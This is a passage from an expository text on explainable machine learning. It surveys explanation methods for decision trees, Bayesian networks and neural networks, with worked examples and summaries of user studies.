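Language models can supply some of this knowledge. In 2025, Ricardo Knauer and colleagues had language models write decision trees from general knowledge, with no training examples. On some small data sets, these trees did better than trees learned from the data. A designer could also ask a language model to suggest concepts and write code to compute them, then let an ordinary learning program decide which ones to use. Somebody would have to check that the code for each concept matches its name. If a test labeled "late payer" also counts people who paid early, the tree will give false explanations even though it is easy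 to read.

### Size and layout

The format of the rules also affects how well people can use them. In 2011, Johan Huysmans and colleagues had people answer questions using decision tables, trees, ordinary if-then rules, and rules based on weighted sums. People were fastest, most accurate and most confident with the tables, and found them easiest to use. A table can contain the same rules as a tree, as the one for the discussion posts does, so a designer can often improve the presentation without changing the model.

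In 2016, Rok Piltaver and colleagues studied trees in more detail, with 98 questions and 69 participants. They varied the number of categories at the ends of the branches, the depth of the tree and the number of branches at each test. The most important factor was how far down the tree people had to go to answer the question. A large tree may therefore be manageable if a person needs only one short path, which is another reason to remove unnecessary conditions. Both studies measured how well people could use a model in front of them, but a person can follow a path correctly without seeing why its tests make sense.

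### Trees that imitate other models

Many accurate models have no single path to show. A random forest combines the votes of many trees, so each case follows many paths, and a neural network has no such paths. A common remedy is to train one tree to reproduce the larger model's predictions. A program called TREPAN did this for neural networks in 1995, using tests of the form "at least two of these three conditions hold".

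Such a tree explains its own predictions, which may differ from the model's. State and colleagues measured fidelity, here the share of cases in which the two agree, for trees with at most three tests on a path. They used five public data sets about income and credit. Some trees imitated a model as a whole, and others imitated it only for inputs similar to the case in question:

| Data set | Fidelity to the whole model | Fidelity near one case |
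|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 92.1% | 94.6% |
| South German Credit | 76.7% | 95.2% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 98.3% | 87.4% |
| Default Credit Card Clients | 92.1% | 99.4% |
| Australian Credit Approval | 90.5% | 99.1% |

For South German Credit, the tree that imitated the whole model disagreed with it in almost a quarter of cases. In those cases, anyone who relied on the tree would get reasons for a decision the model had not made. Deeper trees usually imitate the model better, but their explanations are longer. On the income data, allowing five tests on a path instead of three raised fidelity from 92.1 to 94.8 percent, while the average rule grew from about three conditions to four.

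As Jacovi and Goldberg warned, two models can also make the same prediction for different reasons. State and colleagues compared an ordinary tree trained on the income data with a tree that imitated XGBoost, a more accurate model that combines many trees. Both trees correctly predicted that one person earned more than $50,000. Both used the person's capital gains, but the ordinary tree also used age, while the imitation used education.

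Another weakness of trees that imitate a model near one case is that their content depends on how the designer generates the similar inputs. In these experiments, the program varied only continuous quantities and kept features such as sex and level of education fixed. A tree trained on those inputs cannot include sex as a condition, even if sex strongly affects the model's output, so someone checking for discrimination could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model ignores it.

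### Questions about partly specified cases

REASONX, a program by State and colleagues, can explain an ordinary decision tree or one that imitates another model. Most explanation tools need a value for every input, but people often want to ask about a case before they know all its details.

One example is a tree that predicts whether a cup of water is liquid from the room temperature, T1, and the amount a heater adds to it, T2. The water is liquid if T1 + T2 is between 0 and 100 degrees Celsius. If a user enters only a room temperature of −10 degrees, REASONX can report that the water is liquid when the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees, and not liquid otherwise. The tree's test is easy to understand because the sum is the final temperature. A weighted sum of a person's age and income would be harder to interpret.

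REASONX treats such questions as constraint problems:

1. It turns each path of the tree into a set of linear constraints, which are limits on weighted sums of the inputs.
2. It adds what the user knows about the case, such as T1 = −10.
3. For a contrastive question, it adds a second case with a different prediction, along with any limits on how the two may differ. A user can require, for example, that age must not decrease.
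4. It discards every combination that is impossible and reports what remains. It can also look for the second case that is closest to the first.

Suppose the room is at −10 degrees and the heater adds 20, so the water is liquid. If a user asks for the smallest change that would make the water not liquid, with the room temperature fixed, the answer is that the heater would have to add 10 degrees instead of 20.

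A REASONX query can also cover two models at once, which is useful when a company retrains its model. State and colleagues trained two trees on different halves of the income data. For one person, the first tree switched to predicting an income above $50,000 when capital gains exceeded 5,095.5, while the second required more than 5,119. Advice based on the first tree could therefore fail after retraining. REASONX can search for changes that work in both trees, but it cannot account for a model that has not been trained yet.

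When REASONX explains a tree that imitates another model, it can check its contrastive answers against that model. It samples up to 10,000 cases that fit the answer and reports how many get the expected prediction. REASONX may give no answer, for instance when the tree is not confident enough. With a required confidence of 95 percent and at most three tests on a path, it explained 70 percent of the test cases from the income data, while Anchors, an established tool that searches for a new rule for each case, explained all of them.

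REASONX's rules were right 97.9 percent of the time, compared with 93.0 percent, but this may be partly because REASONX left out the harder cases. Its rules were also slightly longer on average because it reports every condition on the path, including redundant ones.

For now, users have to enter their questions as code, and the program works only with data in tables. State and colleagues have not yet tested whether people find its answers helpful.

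## Bayesian networks: from probabilities to lines of evidence

Like REASONX, a Bayesian network accepts a case with some details missing. But it has no single path to read out as an explanation, because a finding, such as a symptom, can change the probability of an event by several routes at once, both along the arrows and against them.

### A network with six events

Renooij's lecture slides, *Explainable AI and the user*, use a small medical network that shows most of the difficulties. Metastatic cancer (cancer that has spread) can cause a brain tumor and can also raise blood calcium. Either can put the patient in a coma. A tumor also makes a severe headache and a positive brain scan more likely.

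The arrows run from each cause to its direct effects and never form a loop. The probability tables cover every combination of direct causes:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Metastatic cancer | 0.20 |
| Brain tumor | 0.20 with metastatic cancer, 0.05 without |
| Raised calcium | 0.80 with metastatic cancer, 0.20 without |
| Coma | 0.80 with a tumor, raised calcium or both; 0.02 with neither |
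| Severe headache | 0.80 with a tumor, 0.60 without |
| Positive scan | 0.95 with a tumor, 0.10 without |

Multiplying one number from each row gives the probability of a complete description of a patient, and every other probability is a sum of these products. Before any findings, the probability of a tumor is 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.08.

If the patient is in a coma, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

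P(tumor given coma) = P(coma given tumor) × P(tumor) / P(coma)

The first two numbers on the right are 0.80 and 0.08. The third is easiest to find by imagining 10,000 patients who match the tables exactly:

| | Patients | In a coma |
|---|---|---|
| Tumor and raised calcium | 400 | 320 |
| Tumor only | 400 | 320 |
| Raised calcium only | 2,800 | 2,240 |
| Neither | 6,400 | 128 |

In all, 3,008 patients are in a coma, and 640 of them have a tumor, so the probability that a patient in a coma has a tumor is 640 / 3,008, or about 0.21. The same calculation in probabilities is 0.80 × 0.08 / 0.3008.

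Now a blood test shows raised calcium. Only the first and third rows still apply, and 320 of the 2,560 coma patients in those rows have a tumor, so the probability of a tumor falls from 0.21 to 0.125. If we had not known about the coma, the same test would have raised the probability from 0.08 to 0.125.

This effect is called explaining away. When either of two causes could have produced an observed event, evidence for one makes the other less likely. In this network, a patient with raised calcium has the same 0.80 chance of a coma with or without a tumor. Once the doctor knows about the calcium, the coma therefore provides no information about a tumor. The probability of a tumor stays above 0.08 only because raised calcium also increases the probability of metastatic cancer, from 0.20 to 0.50, which gives the patient a 0.125 chance of a tumor.

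People find this hard partly because the network has no arrow between calcium and tumors, and the two become connected through the coma only once someone knows whether the patient is in one. The same blood test also counts in favor of a tumor when the patient is awake and against it when the patient is in a coma, so people can't learn a fixed meaning for it. In experiments that Benjamin Rottman and Reid Hastie published in 2016, people often reduced their belief in one cause too little, or not at all, after learning that the other was present.

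### Weighing each finding

A doctor who sees the final probability will probably ask which findings mattered most. One measure is the weight of evidence, which I. J. Good defined as the logarithm of the ratio of a finding's probability with a tumor to its probability without one. For the positive scan, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5. For the headache, it is 0.80 / 0.60 = 1.33, because most patients without a tumor also have a severe headache.

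The weights of the scan and the headache can simply be added, because neither affects the other once it is settled whether there is a tumor. Lacave and Díez, in *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks* (2002), describe a program that lists such weights for and against a conclusion, like a balance sheet. They note that a finding's weight can depend on when the user entered it. The coma and the calcium show how much:

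| Order | First finding | Second finding |
|---|---|---|
| Coma, then calcium | Coma: up 13 points | Calcium: down 9 points |
| Calcium, then coma | Calcium: up 4.5 points | Coma: no change |

INSITE, which Henri Suermondt developed at Stanford in 1992, avoids this problem by starting from the final result. It removes one finding at a time, recalculates, and measures how far the probability moves. Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues adapted the method for emergency doctors in *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness* (2020). Their network predicts whether an injured patient's blood will fail to clot (coagulopathy).

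They measure the movement with the Hellinger distance. For a yes-or-no event whose probability changes from p to q, this is

√[(√p − √q)² + (√(1−p) − √(1−q))²] / √2

This measure treats a change from 0.90 to 0.91 as larger than one from 0.50 to 0.51, which makes sense because a small step near certainty can remove much of the remaining doubt. The program then sorts the findings by whether each one shifts the probability in the same direction as all the findings together.

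For one patient, the program reported an 11 percent likelihood of coagulopathy, somewhat above average. It listed four findings that supported the increase: fluids given before arrival, a very low consciousness score, blood in the chest and a high-energy injury. The blood pressure, the lactate level and the absence of a long-bone fracture did not support it. Two further levels of detail showed how the findings had changed the estimates of two conditions that nobody had observed directly, the oxygen supply to the tissues and overall injury severity.

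The program automatically sets the cutoff for important findings, lowering it until at least half of all findings qualify. Doctors don't have to choose a threshold, but the method does little to keep the list short, since a patient with 20 findings gets a list of at least ten.

Removing findings one at a time also fails when either of two findings could have the same effect on its own, as Kyrimi and colleagues acknowledge. In the cancer network, for example, a patient's coma and raised calcium together increase the probability of a tumor from 0.08 to 0.125. Removing the coma leaves the probability unchanged, so the coma seems irrelevant. Removing the calcium raises it to 0.21, so the calcium seems to count against a tumor. The program would report an increased risk, with one finding against a tumor and none in favor.

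Removing combinations of findings would reveal the interaction, but each new finding doubles the number of combinations. *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences* (Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues, 2025) instead describes an interaction in three parts: what the finding would contribute alone, how the other findings change the situation, and what it contributes given them. The explanation for the coma would read: "By itself, the coma would make a tumor considerably more likely. But the raised calcium could also have caused it. Given the calcium, the coma makes no difference." This is longer than a list of weights, but unlike with the earlier explanations, a doctor could use it to follow the result.

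### Following the chains

A weight shows that a finding matters, but not why. To explain why, a program can trace the chains of arrows that connect the finding to the conclusion. INSITE lists these chains and discards any that contain an event whose probability hardly changed, since little information can have passed through it. It then deletes arrows from the remaining chains and recalculates to see how much each one matters. BANTER, a later teaching program, defines the strength of a chain as the smallest change in probability along it. It shows the strongest chains, choosing shorter ones when strengths are equal.

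Nyberg and colleagues use an invented skin disease to show how two chains can pull in opposite directions. Visiting a certain beach can cause the disease and also leads people to use a certain sunscreen, which slightly protects against it. Someone learns that a patient used the sunscreen:

1. This makes it much more likely that the patient visited the beach, which raises the probability of the disease by 32 percentage points.
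2. The sunscreen itself lowers the probability by 4 points.
3. Overall, the probability rises by 28 points.

Seeing both chains makes it clear that the sunscreen is mainly a sign of having been to the beach. A person who saw only the total might conclude that the sunscreen causes the disease.

The program has to word the two chains differently because the first begins by going against an arrow. Using sunscreen is evidence of a visit to the beach, not its cause. Even when a chain follows an arrow, causal wording is safe only if the designer meant the arrows as causes. Renooij warns that networks with different arrows can represent the same probabilities. In the cancer network, reversing the arrow between metastatic cancer and the brain tumor and adjusting the tables would give the same answer to every question. A program that turned arrows into sentences would then print that brain tumors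 cause metastatic cancer. Networks learned from data are especially prone to this error, because the data alone often don't determine which way an arrow should point.

### When chains belong together

Listing chains separately works for the sunscreen because the chains' effects nearly add up, but it does not work for the coma and the calcium. *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that decides which chains a program must explain together. A factor argument is a chain, or several joined chains, leading from findings to the event in question. The name comes from the probability tables, which the method treats as factors to multiply.

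The program proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It finds the chains from each finding to the event in question.
2. It works along each chain, one table at a time. At each table it calculates how the incoming information changes the odds of the next event, compared with what the table implies when nothing is known.
3. It joins two or more chains and calculates their effect together.
4. It compares this joint effect with the product of the separate effects. If the two are close, it explains the chains separately. If not, it explains them as one argument.
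5. It sorts the arguments by strength and prints the strongest.

The simplest case where chains belong together has two coins, A and B, and an event C that happens only if both land heads. At first the odds of C are 1 to 3. Learning only that A landed heads triples the odds to 1 to 1, and learning only that B did has the same effect. If the two effects were independent, both findings together would multiply the odds by 9, to 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. In fact C is certain once both coins are known to have landed heads, so an explanation that treated the coins separately would leave a quarter of the probability unexplained.

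The same comparison also reveals explaining away. Taken separately, the coma multiplies the odds of a tumor by about 3.1 and the calcium by about 1.6. Applying both factors to the prior odds would give a probability of 0.31 instead of the correct 0.125.

Sevilla and colleagues demonstrate the method on a well-known network about lung diseases, using a patient who has an abnormal X-ray but not tuberculosis. The absence of tuberculosis is no evidence about lung cancer by itself, but the X-ray suggests that the patient has one or the other, so ruling out tuberculosis makes lung cancer more likely. This is explaining away in reverse. The program therefore explains the two findings together. In its contrastive mode, it first describes what the X-ray would usually suggest and then how the absence of tuberculosis changes this.

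These arguments only approximate the network's calculation. Sevilla and colleagues tested seven networks with 5 to 37 events, using randomly chosen findings and questions. The probabilities implied by the arguments differed from those of a standard algorithm by 0.07 to 0.14 on average, although the two were closely correlated (rank correlation of at least 0.92). These errors are larger than the increase from 0.08 to 0.125 in the cancer example. The method is therefore better for deciding which arguments to present, and in what order, than for stating how much each contributed.

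### Telling a story instead

All these methods explain how findings change the probability of one event. Another approach looks for the combination of events that best accounts for the findings. The classic version, called the most probable explanation, is the most likely combination of values for all the unobserved events, given the findings. Finding it can take a very long time in a large network.

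For the patient in a coma, the most probable explanation is raised calcium, no metastatic cancer, no tumor, a negative scan and a severe headache. The scan and the headache don't belong in this explanation because they did not cause the coma. The explanation also has a probability of only 0.22. The second most probable explanation, at 0.18, differs only in that the patient has metastatic cancer, which the doctor would very much want to know about.

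*Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* (2014) instead proposes comparing how likely the findings are if an explanation is true with how likely they are if it is false, and choosing the explanation with the highest ratio. An explanation may leave events out. In the example, the best explanation is just "raised calcium", since a coma is about 12 times as likely with raised calcium as without it. Adding "no tumor" lowers the ratio to 7.5, so the method leaves it out.

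This seems closer to how people explain things. In *Evaluating Computational Models of Explanation Using Human Judgments*, Pacer and colleagues ran two experiments that asked people either to give the best explanation of an event or to rate explanations. The most relevant explanation and a method called the causal explanation tree both matched people's answers better than the most probable explanation did. This fits Miller's finding that people choose a few causes and don't simply look for whatever is most probable. But the short answer leaves out the metastatic cancer, whose probability is now 0.45, so it may satisfy a reader and still be a poor basis for treatment.

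Scenarios keep more than one possibility in view. Marek Druzdzel and Max Henrion proposed that a program select the events relevant to a question and arrange their values into short causal stories. It then shows the most probable stories in which the conclusion is true next to the most probable ones in which it is false. If the doctor asks about a tumor in the coma patient, the comparison might include these:

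- The patient has raised calcium but neither metastatic cancer nor a tumor, and the calcium caused the coma (0.40).
- Metastatic cancer raised the calcium, which caused the coma, and there is no tumor (0.34).
- The patient has a brain tumor, without metastatic cancer or raised calcium, and it caused the coma (0.09).

The doctor can see which evidence counts against a tumor and which other illness to check for. Lacave and Díez point out that the network does not calculate by comparing scenarios, so they do not describe the program's steps. The scenarios are still faithful to the model because their probabilities follow from the same tables as the result.

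A doctor may also want to know what would change the conclusion. In Renooij's example from a network on heart disease in newborns, two findings are enough to determine the classification, and a different X-ray result would change it. These are the same sufficient reasons and contrastive answers used with decision trees. But they require turning the probability into a category, and Kyrimi and colleagues object that such explanations depend on where the designer sets the cutoff. When a probability varies continuously, it might be better to tell the doctor that a positive scan would raise the coma patient's chance of a tumor from 0.21 to 0.72.

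### Replacing numbers with signs

Horacek's remedy for Bayesian networks was to replace the numbers with qualitative descriptions. The most drastic way to do this is a qualitative probabilistic network, which Michael Wellman introduced in 1990. It keeps the arrows but replaces each probability table with signs. An arrow has a plus if the cause makes the effect more likely, or at least no less likely, whatever values the other causes take. It has a minus in the opposite case, a 0 if there is no influence, and a question mark if the direction is unknown or varies.

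To find how one event affects another, the program combines signs in two ways. It multiplies them along a chain and adds them when several chains lead to the same event:

| Signs | Along one chain | From separate chains |
|---|---|---|
| + and + | + | + |
| + and − | − | ? |
| − and − | + | − |
| 0 and any sign | 0 | The other sign |
| ? and +, − or ? | ? | ? |

Explaining away, the influence of one cause on another once their common effect is known, needs a separate sign. In the cancer network, the program multiplies the probability of a coma with both causes by the probability with neither: 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.016. It compares this with the product of the probabilities with each cause alone, 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. The first product is smaller, so the sign is negative.

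Suppose the patient is in a coma and the blood test shows raised calcium. The effect on the tumor works out like this:

1. Raised calcium is evidence of metastatic cancer (+), which can cause a tumor (+). Along this chain, plus times plus gives a plus.
2. Raised calcium also accounts for the coma, which makes a tumor less necessary as an explanation. This gives a minus.
3. A plus and a minus from separate chains give a question mark.

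The blood test lowers the probability of a tumor from 0.21 to 0.125, but a reader cannot tell from the signs alone whether it makes a tumor more or less likely. Such conflicts are common, according to Lacave and Díez, and they tend to arise where people most need help, since few people need a program to explain an expected conclusion when two pieces of evidence agree.

Renooij and Linda van der Gaag reduced the problem by separating strong influences from weak ones, so that a strong negative influence outweighs a weak positive one. This helps when experts have no reliable numbers. When the probability tables exist, a program can calculate the overall direction exactly and use the signs only to phrase the explanation: "The raised calcium points to metastatic cancer, which can cause tumors. But it also accounts for the coma, and this effect is larger."

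Sign-based wording can also exaggerate. In Druzdzel and Henrion's template for explaining away, once one cause explains the effect, there is no evidence for the other. If that were true here, the tumor's probability would return to 0.08, but it is still 50% higher than that.

### Replacing numbers with words

A milder remedy is to keep the calculation and put only the result into words. In 1990 Christopher Elsaesser proposed fixed phrases for ranges of probability, such as "almost certain" for 0.91 to 0.99, "improbable" for 0.09 to 0.18 and "highly improbable" for 0.01 to 0.08. He also proposed phrases for changes in probability, based on the ratio of the new value to the old, such as "much more likely" for a ratio between 2.5 and 5.

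By these rules, the coma makes a tumor "much more likely", because 0.21 is 2.7 times 0.08. A patient's family might think a tumor is now likely, when the odds are still almost four to one against it. Elsaesser and Henrion later found that the phrases people choose for a change depend more on the difference between the two probabilities than on their ratio. The increase here is 13 percentage points, so a more modest phrase would be better.

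Readers also attach very different numbers to the same phrase. In 1951 the office of Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, described an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on this wording what odds they meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. A study in 24 countries, published by David Budescu and colleagues in 2014, found that readers took phrases such as "very likely" in international climate reports to mean something closer to even odds than the reports intended. Their readings were closer to the intended meaning when the number range appeared next to the phrase.

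This suggests using both. BARD, a program for teams of analysts, does so with a standard scale from the American intelligence services. *BARD* (2020) reports that its developers had not yet tested whether the explanations improve people's analyses. Some users want more numbers. Renooij mentions users of a real application who asked for a 95 percent confidence interval with each prediction.

Readers can also misread the numbers in an explanation. The program for emergency doctors printed that a patient with an 11 percent likelihood of coagulopathy had a "14% INCREASE in risk". This meant 14 percent above the average patient's risk of just under 10 percent, but a hurried reader could take it to mean 14 percentage points. The wording "11 in 100, compared with about 10 in 100 for an average patient" would be safer.

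Horacek was right that exact probabilities alone are a poor explanation, but the evidence favors adding words to the numbers over replacing the numbers with words. Neither approach solves the harder problem of showing how the findings combine.

### What user studies have found

Nyberg and colleagues ran the most informative test, because it measured whether people could answer questions correctly. They recruited people in the United Kingdom, most of whom had little or no experience of Bayesian networks. After a tutorial, 124 people entered the main study, in four groups. One group saw only a standard display of the network. The others also had written explanations, colored and animated diagrams, or both. The two test networks were fictional, and each had two versions with different correct answers, so that people could not rely on common sense alone.

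The table shows how much each kind of explanation multiplied the odds of a correct answer, compared with the standard display:

| Question about | Text | Diagrams | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect of one finding | 10.1 | 5.6 | 13.5 |
| Findings that interact | 3.9 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| The chains a finding travels | 4.1 | 4.6 | 9.1 |

These gains are large, though smallest for the interactions, which include explaining away. But participants could find many of the answers directly in the explanations. One question, for example, asked whether a chain "greatly increases" or "moderately increases" a probability, and the text used one of those phrases. None of the explanations detectably improved answers to questions that required taking the explained chain one step further. Participants had not learned to reason with the network, at least after a short training.

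The networks were also very small, and the researchers wrote the explanations by hand from templates. They expect the method to become unwieldy for larger networks, because it describes every arrow in a chain.

Most other studies asked people for their opinions. In *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?* (2021), Butz, Schulz and colleagues showed 20 people a network about a murder case with four kinds of explanation: an argument tree, scenarios, a table with three levels of detail, and a written account of the most probable explanation. Participants found the plain network and the scenarios easiest to understand. Eleven people called the table the most confusing, and 13 could not draw a conclusion from it. The murder case came from the paper that introduced the scenario method, which probably gave scenarios an advantage. A fuller report, *Investigating the understandability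 of XAI methods for enhanced user experience* (2022), again measured how well people thought they understood.

The confusing table was an early version of the three-level explanation for emergency doctors, which Kyrimi and colleagues tested with 16 clinicians and ten real cases. Each clinician first judged every case alone, then saw the network's prediction for half the cases and the prediction with an explanation for the other half. The results were mixed:

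- In 71 percent of the responses, the explanation included at least half the findings that the clinician had considered important.
- For patients who did have coagulopathy, clinicians rated the risk higher when they had the explanation. For the other patients it made no detectable difference.
- The explanation did not detectably increase trust in the prediction, and no clinician changed what they would do next.
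- Clinicians rated about 65 percent of the explanations as clear, but many found the detailed levels too wordy.

The first result is weaker than it seems, because the program includes at least half the findings by design and the score did not penalize extra ones. The study also used only cases that the network had predicted correctly, so it could not show whether an explanation helps a doctor notice a wrong prediction, which is one of the main reasons to want explanations.

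Sevilla and colleagues compared factor arguments with this three-level method and with a plain statement of how the probability had changed. They recruited 25 people with a background in computing or engineering and kept the answers of 21. On a five-point scale for how well the explanation helped them understand the result, factor arguments scored 4.1 and the other two each scored 3.2. Factor arguments also received 27 of 41 votes in a direct comparison. When asked about combinations, most people wanted the plain statement together with the factor arguments, which would show them both what had changed and why. A few found the factor arguments too detailed.

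A larger study tested factor arguments on people outside computing. Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín, in *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public* (2025), recruited 124 people, gave them a short introduction and a quiz, and analyzed the answers of the 88 who passed quality checks. Each person saw a prediction about a car accident, first without an explanation and then with one. In one case, the car had anti-lock brakes but no airbags, and the driver's medical costs were around $10,000. These facts raised the probability of severe damage to the car from 12.8 to 55.3 percent.

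Most people found the prediction clear even without an explanation, but still wanted one. After reading it, most agreed that it helped them understand the prediction and increased their trust. The study had no comparison group and no wrong predictions, so the results show that people liked the explanation, but not that they had good reason to trust the network more. The sample was also more selective than "general public" suggests, because the study excluded 25 people who scored less than 4 out of 5 on the quiz. The introduction left out reasoning between causes as too difficult, although the test cases involved it.

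The participants' comments are more useful than their ratings. They wanted to know how much each fact had contributed, especially when facts pointed in different directions. They also asked where the initial probabilities came from, which an explanation can include only if someone has recorded the sources. Some noticed that the text described a chain as "weakly" raising the likelihood of severe damage while the diagram showed a large jump. The text covered only that chain, while the diagram showed the effect of all the facts together. Updating the diagram one step at a time would remove this confusion.

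In all these studies, people judged or used explanations that researchers had designed. Tesic and Hahn, in *Human-Generated Explanations of Inferences in Bayesian Networks*, instead asked human experts to explain what a network had inferred. They concluded that the experts' explanations revealed limitations in the existing algorithms, and that such concrete examples give designers a better target than general lists of what makes an explanation good.

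## Neural networks: explanations from changing the input

A neural network has only activations between its input and its output, whereas a Bayesian network has named events between the evidence and the conclusion. Horacek therefore resorted to rerunning the neural network with similar inputs. He also suggested comparing the scores of the possible outputs, which would show whether another answer was nearly chosen.

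The best-known methods of this kind are gradients, LIME, Shapley values and counterfactuals. The first three produce an attribution, which is a number for each input representing how much it contributed to the result. A counterfactual is an altered input that gets a different result.

### Gradients

A gradient measures how fast a trained network's output would change if each input in a particular case changed very slightly. Training software already computes such rates, so a program can calculate the gradient without rerunning the network on altered inputs. For an image, the program can display these rates as a saliency map, in which the brightest pixels are the ones the output is most sensitive to.

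The gradient can be zero for an input that determined the result. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network whose output equals its single input up to 1 and stays at 1 after that. If the input is 2, a slight change doesn't change the output, so the gradient is 0. But with an input of 0, the output would have been 0 instead of 1.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the case with a baseline, such as a black image. The program moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and averages the gradients along the way. If input i has the value xᵢ in the case and bᵢ in the baseline, its attribution is

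(xᵢ − bᵢ) × (average gradient for input i along the line)

In the example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the whole change in the output. The attributions always add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output, a property called completeness. The baseline has to suit the question, because an input whose value equals its baseline value gets an attribution of zero. With a black baseline, for example, black pixels cannot count as important.

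### LIME

LIME makes larger alterations and works with any model, because it needs only the outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe how it explains the label of an image:

1. Divide the image into patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies with random patches grayed out, and run the model on each.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
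4. Fit a weighted sum that predicts the model's output from which patches are present, using no more than about ten patches.

The weights in this sum are the attributions. When a Google network labeled an acoustic guitar as electric, the patches that counted toward "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which made the mistake understandable.

Ribeiro and colleagues also trained a deliberately bad classifier on 20 photographs in which all the wolves, and none of the huskies, were in snow. They showed 10 of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible factor. After seeing LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This shows that explanations based on altered inputs can expose a fault, though few faults are as easy to recognize.

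LIME can explain an image's label only in terms of patches of the image. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", the presence or absence of patches cannot explain the label.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted them to models under the name SHAP. Let N be the set of all n inputs. For any subset S, let v(S) be the average output when the inputs in S keep their actual values and the others vary. The attribution of input i is

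φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every subset S of N that does not contain i. The second bracket is the change in the average output when the program fixes input i after those in S. The first is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The result is the average contribution of input i over all orders. The number of subsets doubles with each extra input, so programs usually estimate the sum.

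Lundberg and Lee showed that only this formula gives attributions with three properties. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. A missing input gets an attribution of zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other inputs, that input's attribution does not fall.

Two small cases show what the numbers leave out. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent, each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and both happen to be 1. The average outputs are:

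| Inputs fixed at 1 | "x1 and x2" | "x1 or x2" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Only x1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Only x2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

There are only two orders, so x1 comes first half the time and second half the time:

- For "x1 and x2", its attribution is ½ × (1/2 − 1/4) + ½ × (1 − 1/2) = 3/8.
- For "x1 or x2", its attribution is ½ × (1 − 3/4) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 1/8.

The calculation for x2 is the same, so the inputs get equal shares in both cases, even though "x1 and x2" needed both inputs and either would have been enough for "x1 or x2".

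A reader cannot tell which case applies from the size of the shares, because that size depends on how far the output is above its average. If each input were 1 about 87 percent of the time, "x1 and x2" would also have an average of 3/4, and each input would get 1/8. If a credit network reports that two unpaid bills each added 1/8 to an applicant's risk score, she cannot tell whether paying one of them would be enough.

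### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual would show her how many of the bills she has to pay to change the result. Paying one is enough if the network refuses only when both are unpaid, but she has to pay both if a single unpaid bill leads to a refusal.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who was denied a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have received it with £45,000. The EU's highest court suggested this kind of answer for credit profiles. To find a counterfactual, a program looks for the altered input x′ that minimizes

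λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the network's output for the altered input, y′ is the desired output, and d is the distance between the altered input and the original x. The program increases λ until the output is close enough to y′.

The suggested change depends heavily on how the designer measures distance between inputs. Wachter and colleagues tested a small network that predicts law students' grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. With a simple distance measure, the method changed one student's race to 0.3, on a scale where 0 meant white and 1 meant black. When they allowed only 0 or 1 for race, it changed another student's earlier grade average to −1.6.

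Scaling each input by how much it typically varies produced usable counterfactuals. For example, the network would have predicted an average score for one black student if the student had scored 33.5 on the exam instead of 28 and had been white. This is good evidence that the network used race. But the counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, so an input that does not appear in a counterfactual may still matter.

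For images, the smallest change that alters the label is often useless as an explanation. Researchers have long used the same kind of search to produce adversarial perturbations, which people can barely see but which give an image a completely different label. Such a change is a correct counterfactual, but people learn nothing about the picture from it. Wachter and colleagues concluded that an altered input has to be possible as well as close to the original.

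### Inputs that could never occur

Attribution methods also use impossible inputs. To calculate v(S), SHAP programs commonly treat the inputs as independent and fill in the missing values from other people's records. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, where this can combine "never married" with "husband". No such person appears in the training data, so the network's output may be arbitrary, but that output still counts toward the average.

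One remedy is to fill in only values that are realistic given the fixed ones. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) argues for this because records that combine values from different cases can break constraints that hold in real data. But this method can give credit to an input that the network does not use. Suppose the output is just x1, which averages 1/2, and x2 always equals x1. Fixing x2 then also fixes x1, so when both are 1, each gets an attribution of 1/4. If the two inputs were independent, x1 would correctly get 1/2 and x2 would get 0.

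*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) adds that the realistic version violates natural axioms and can still be manipulated. A compromise in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) is more robust to changes in how the model treats unrealistic inputs, but loses some causal accuracy. Independent values seem better for checking whether a network uses a person's sex, because an input the network ignores always gets zero. Either way, the explanation should specify how the program filled in the missing values.

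### Methods that disagree

Different methods often give different reasons for the same result. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had seen them disagree. They also compared six methods on four data sets. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods ranked fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely (rank correlation 0.90), but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, hardly agreed (0.001).

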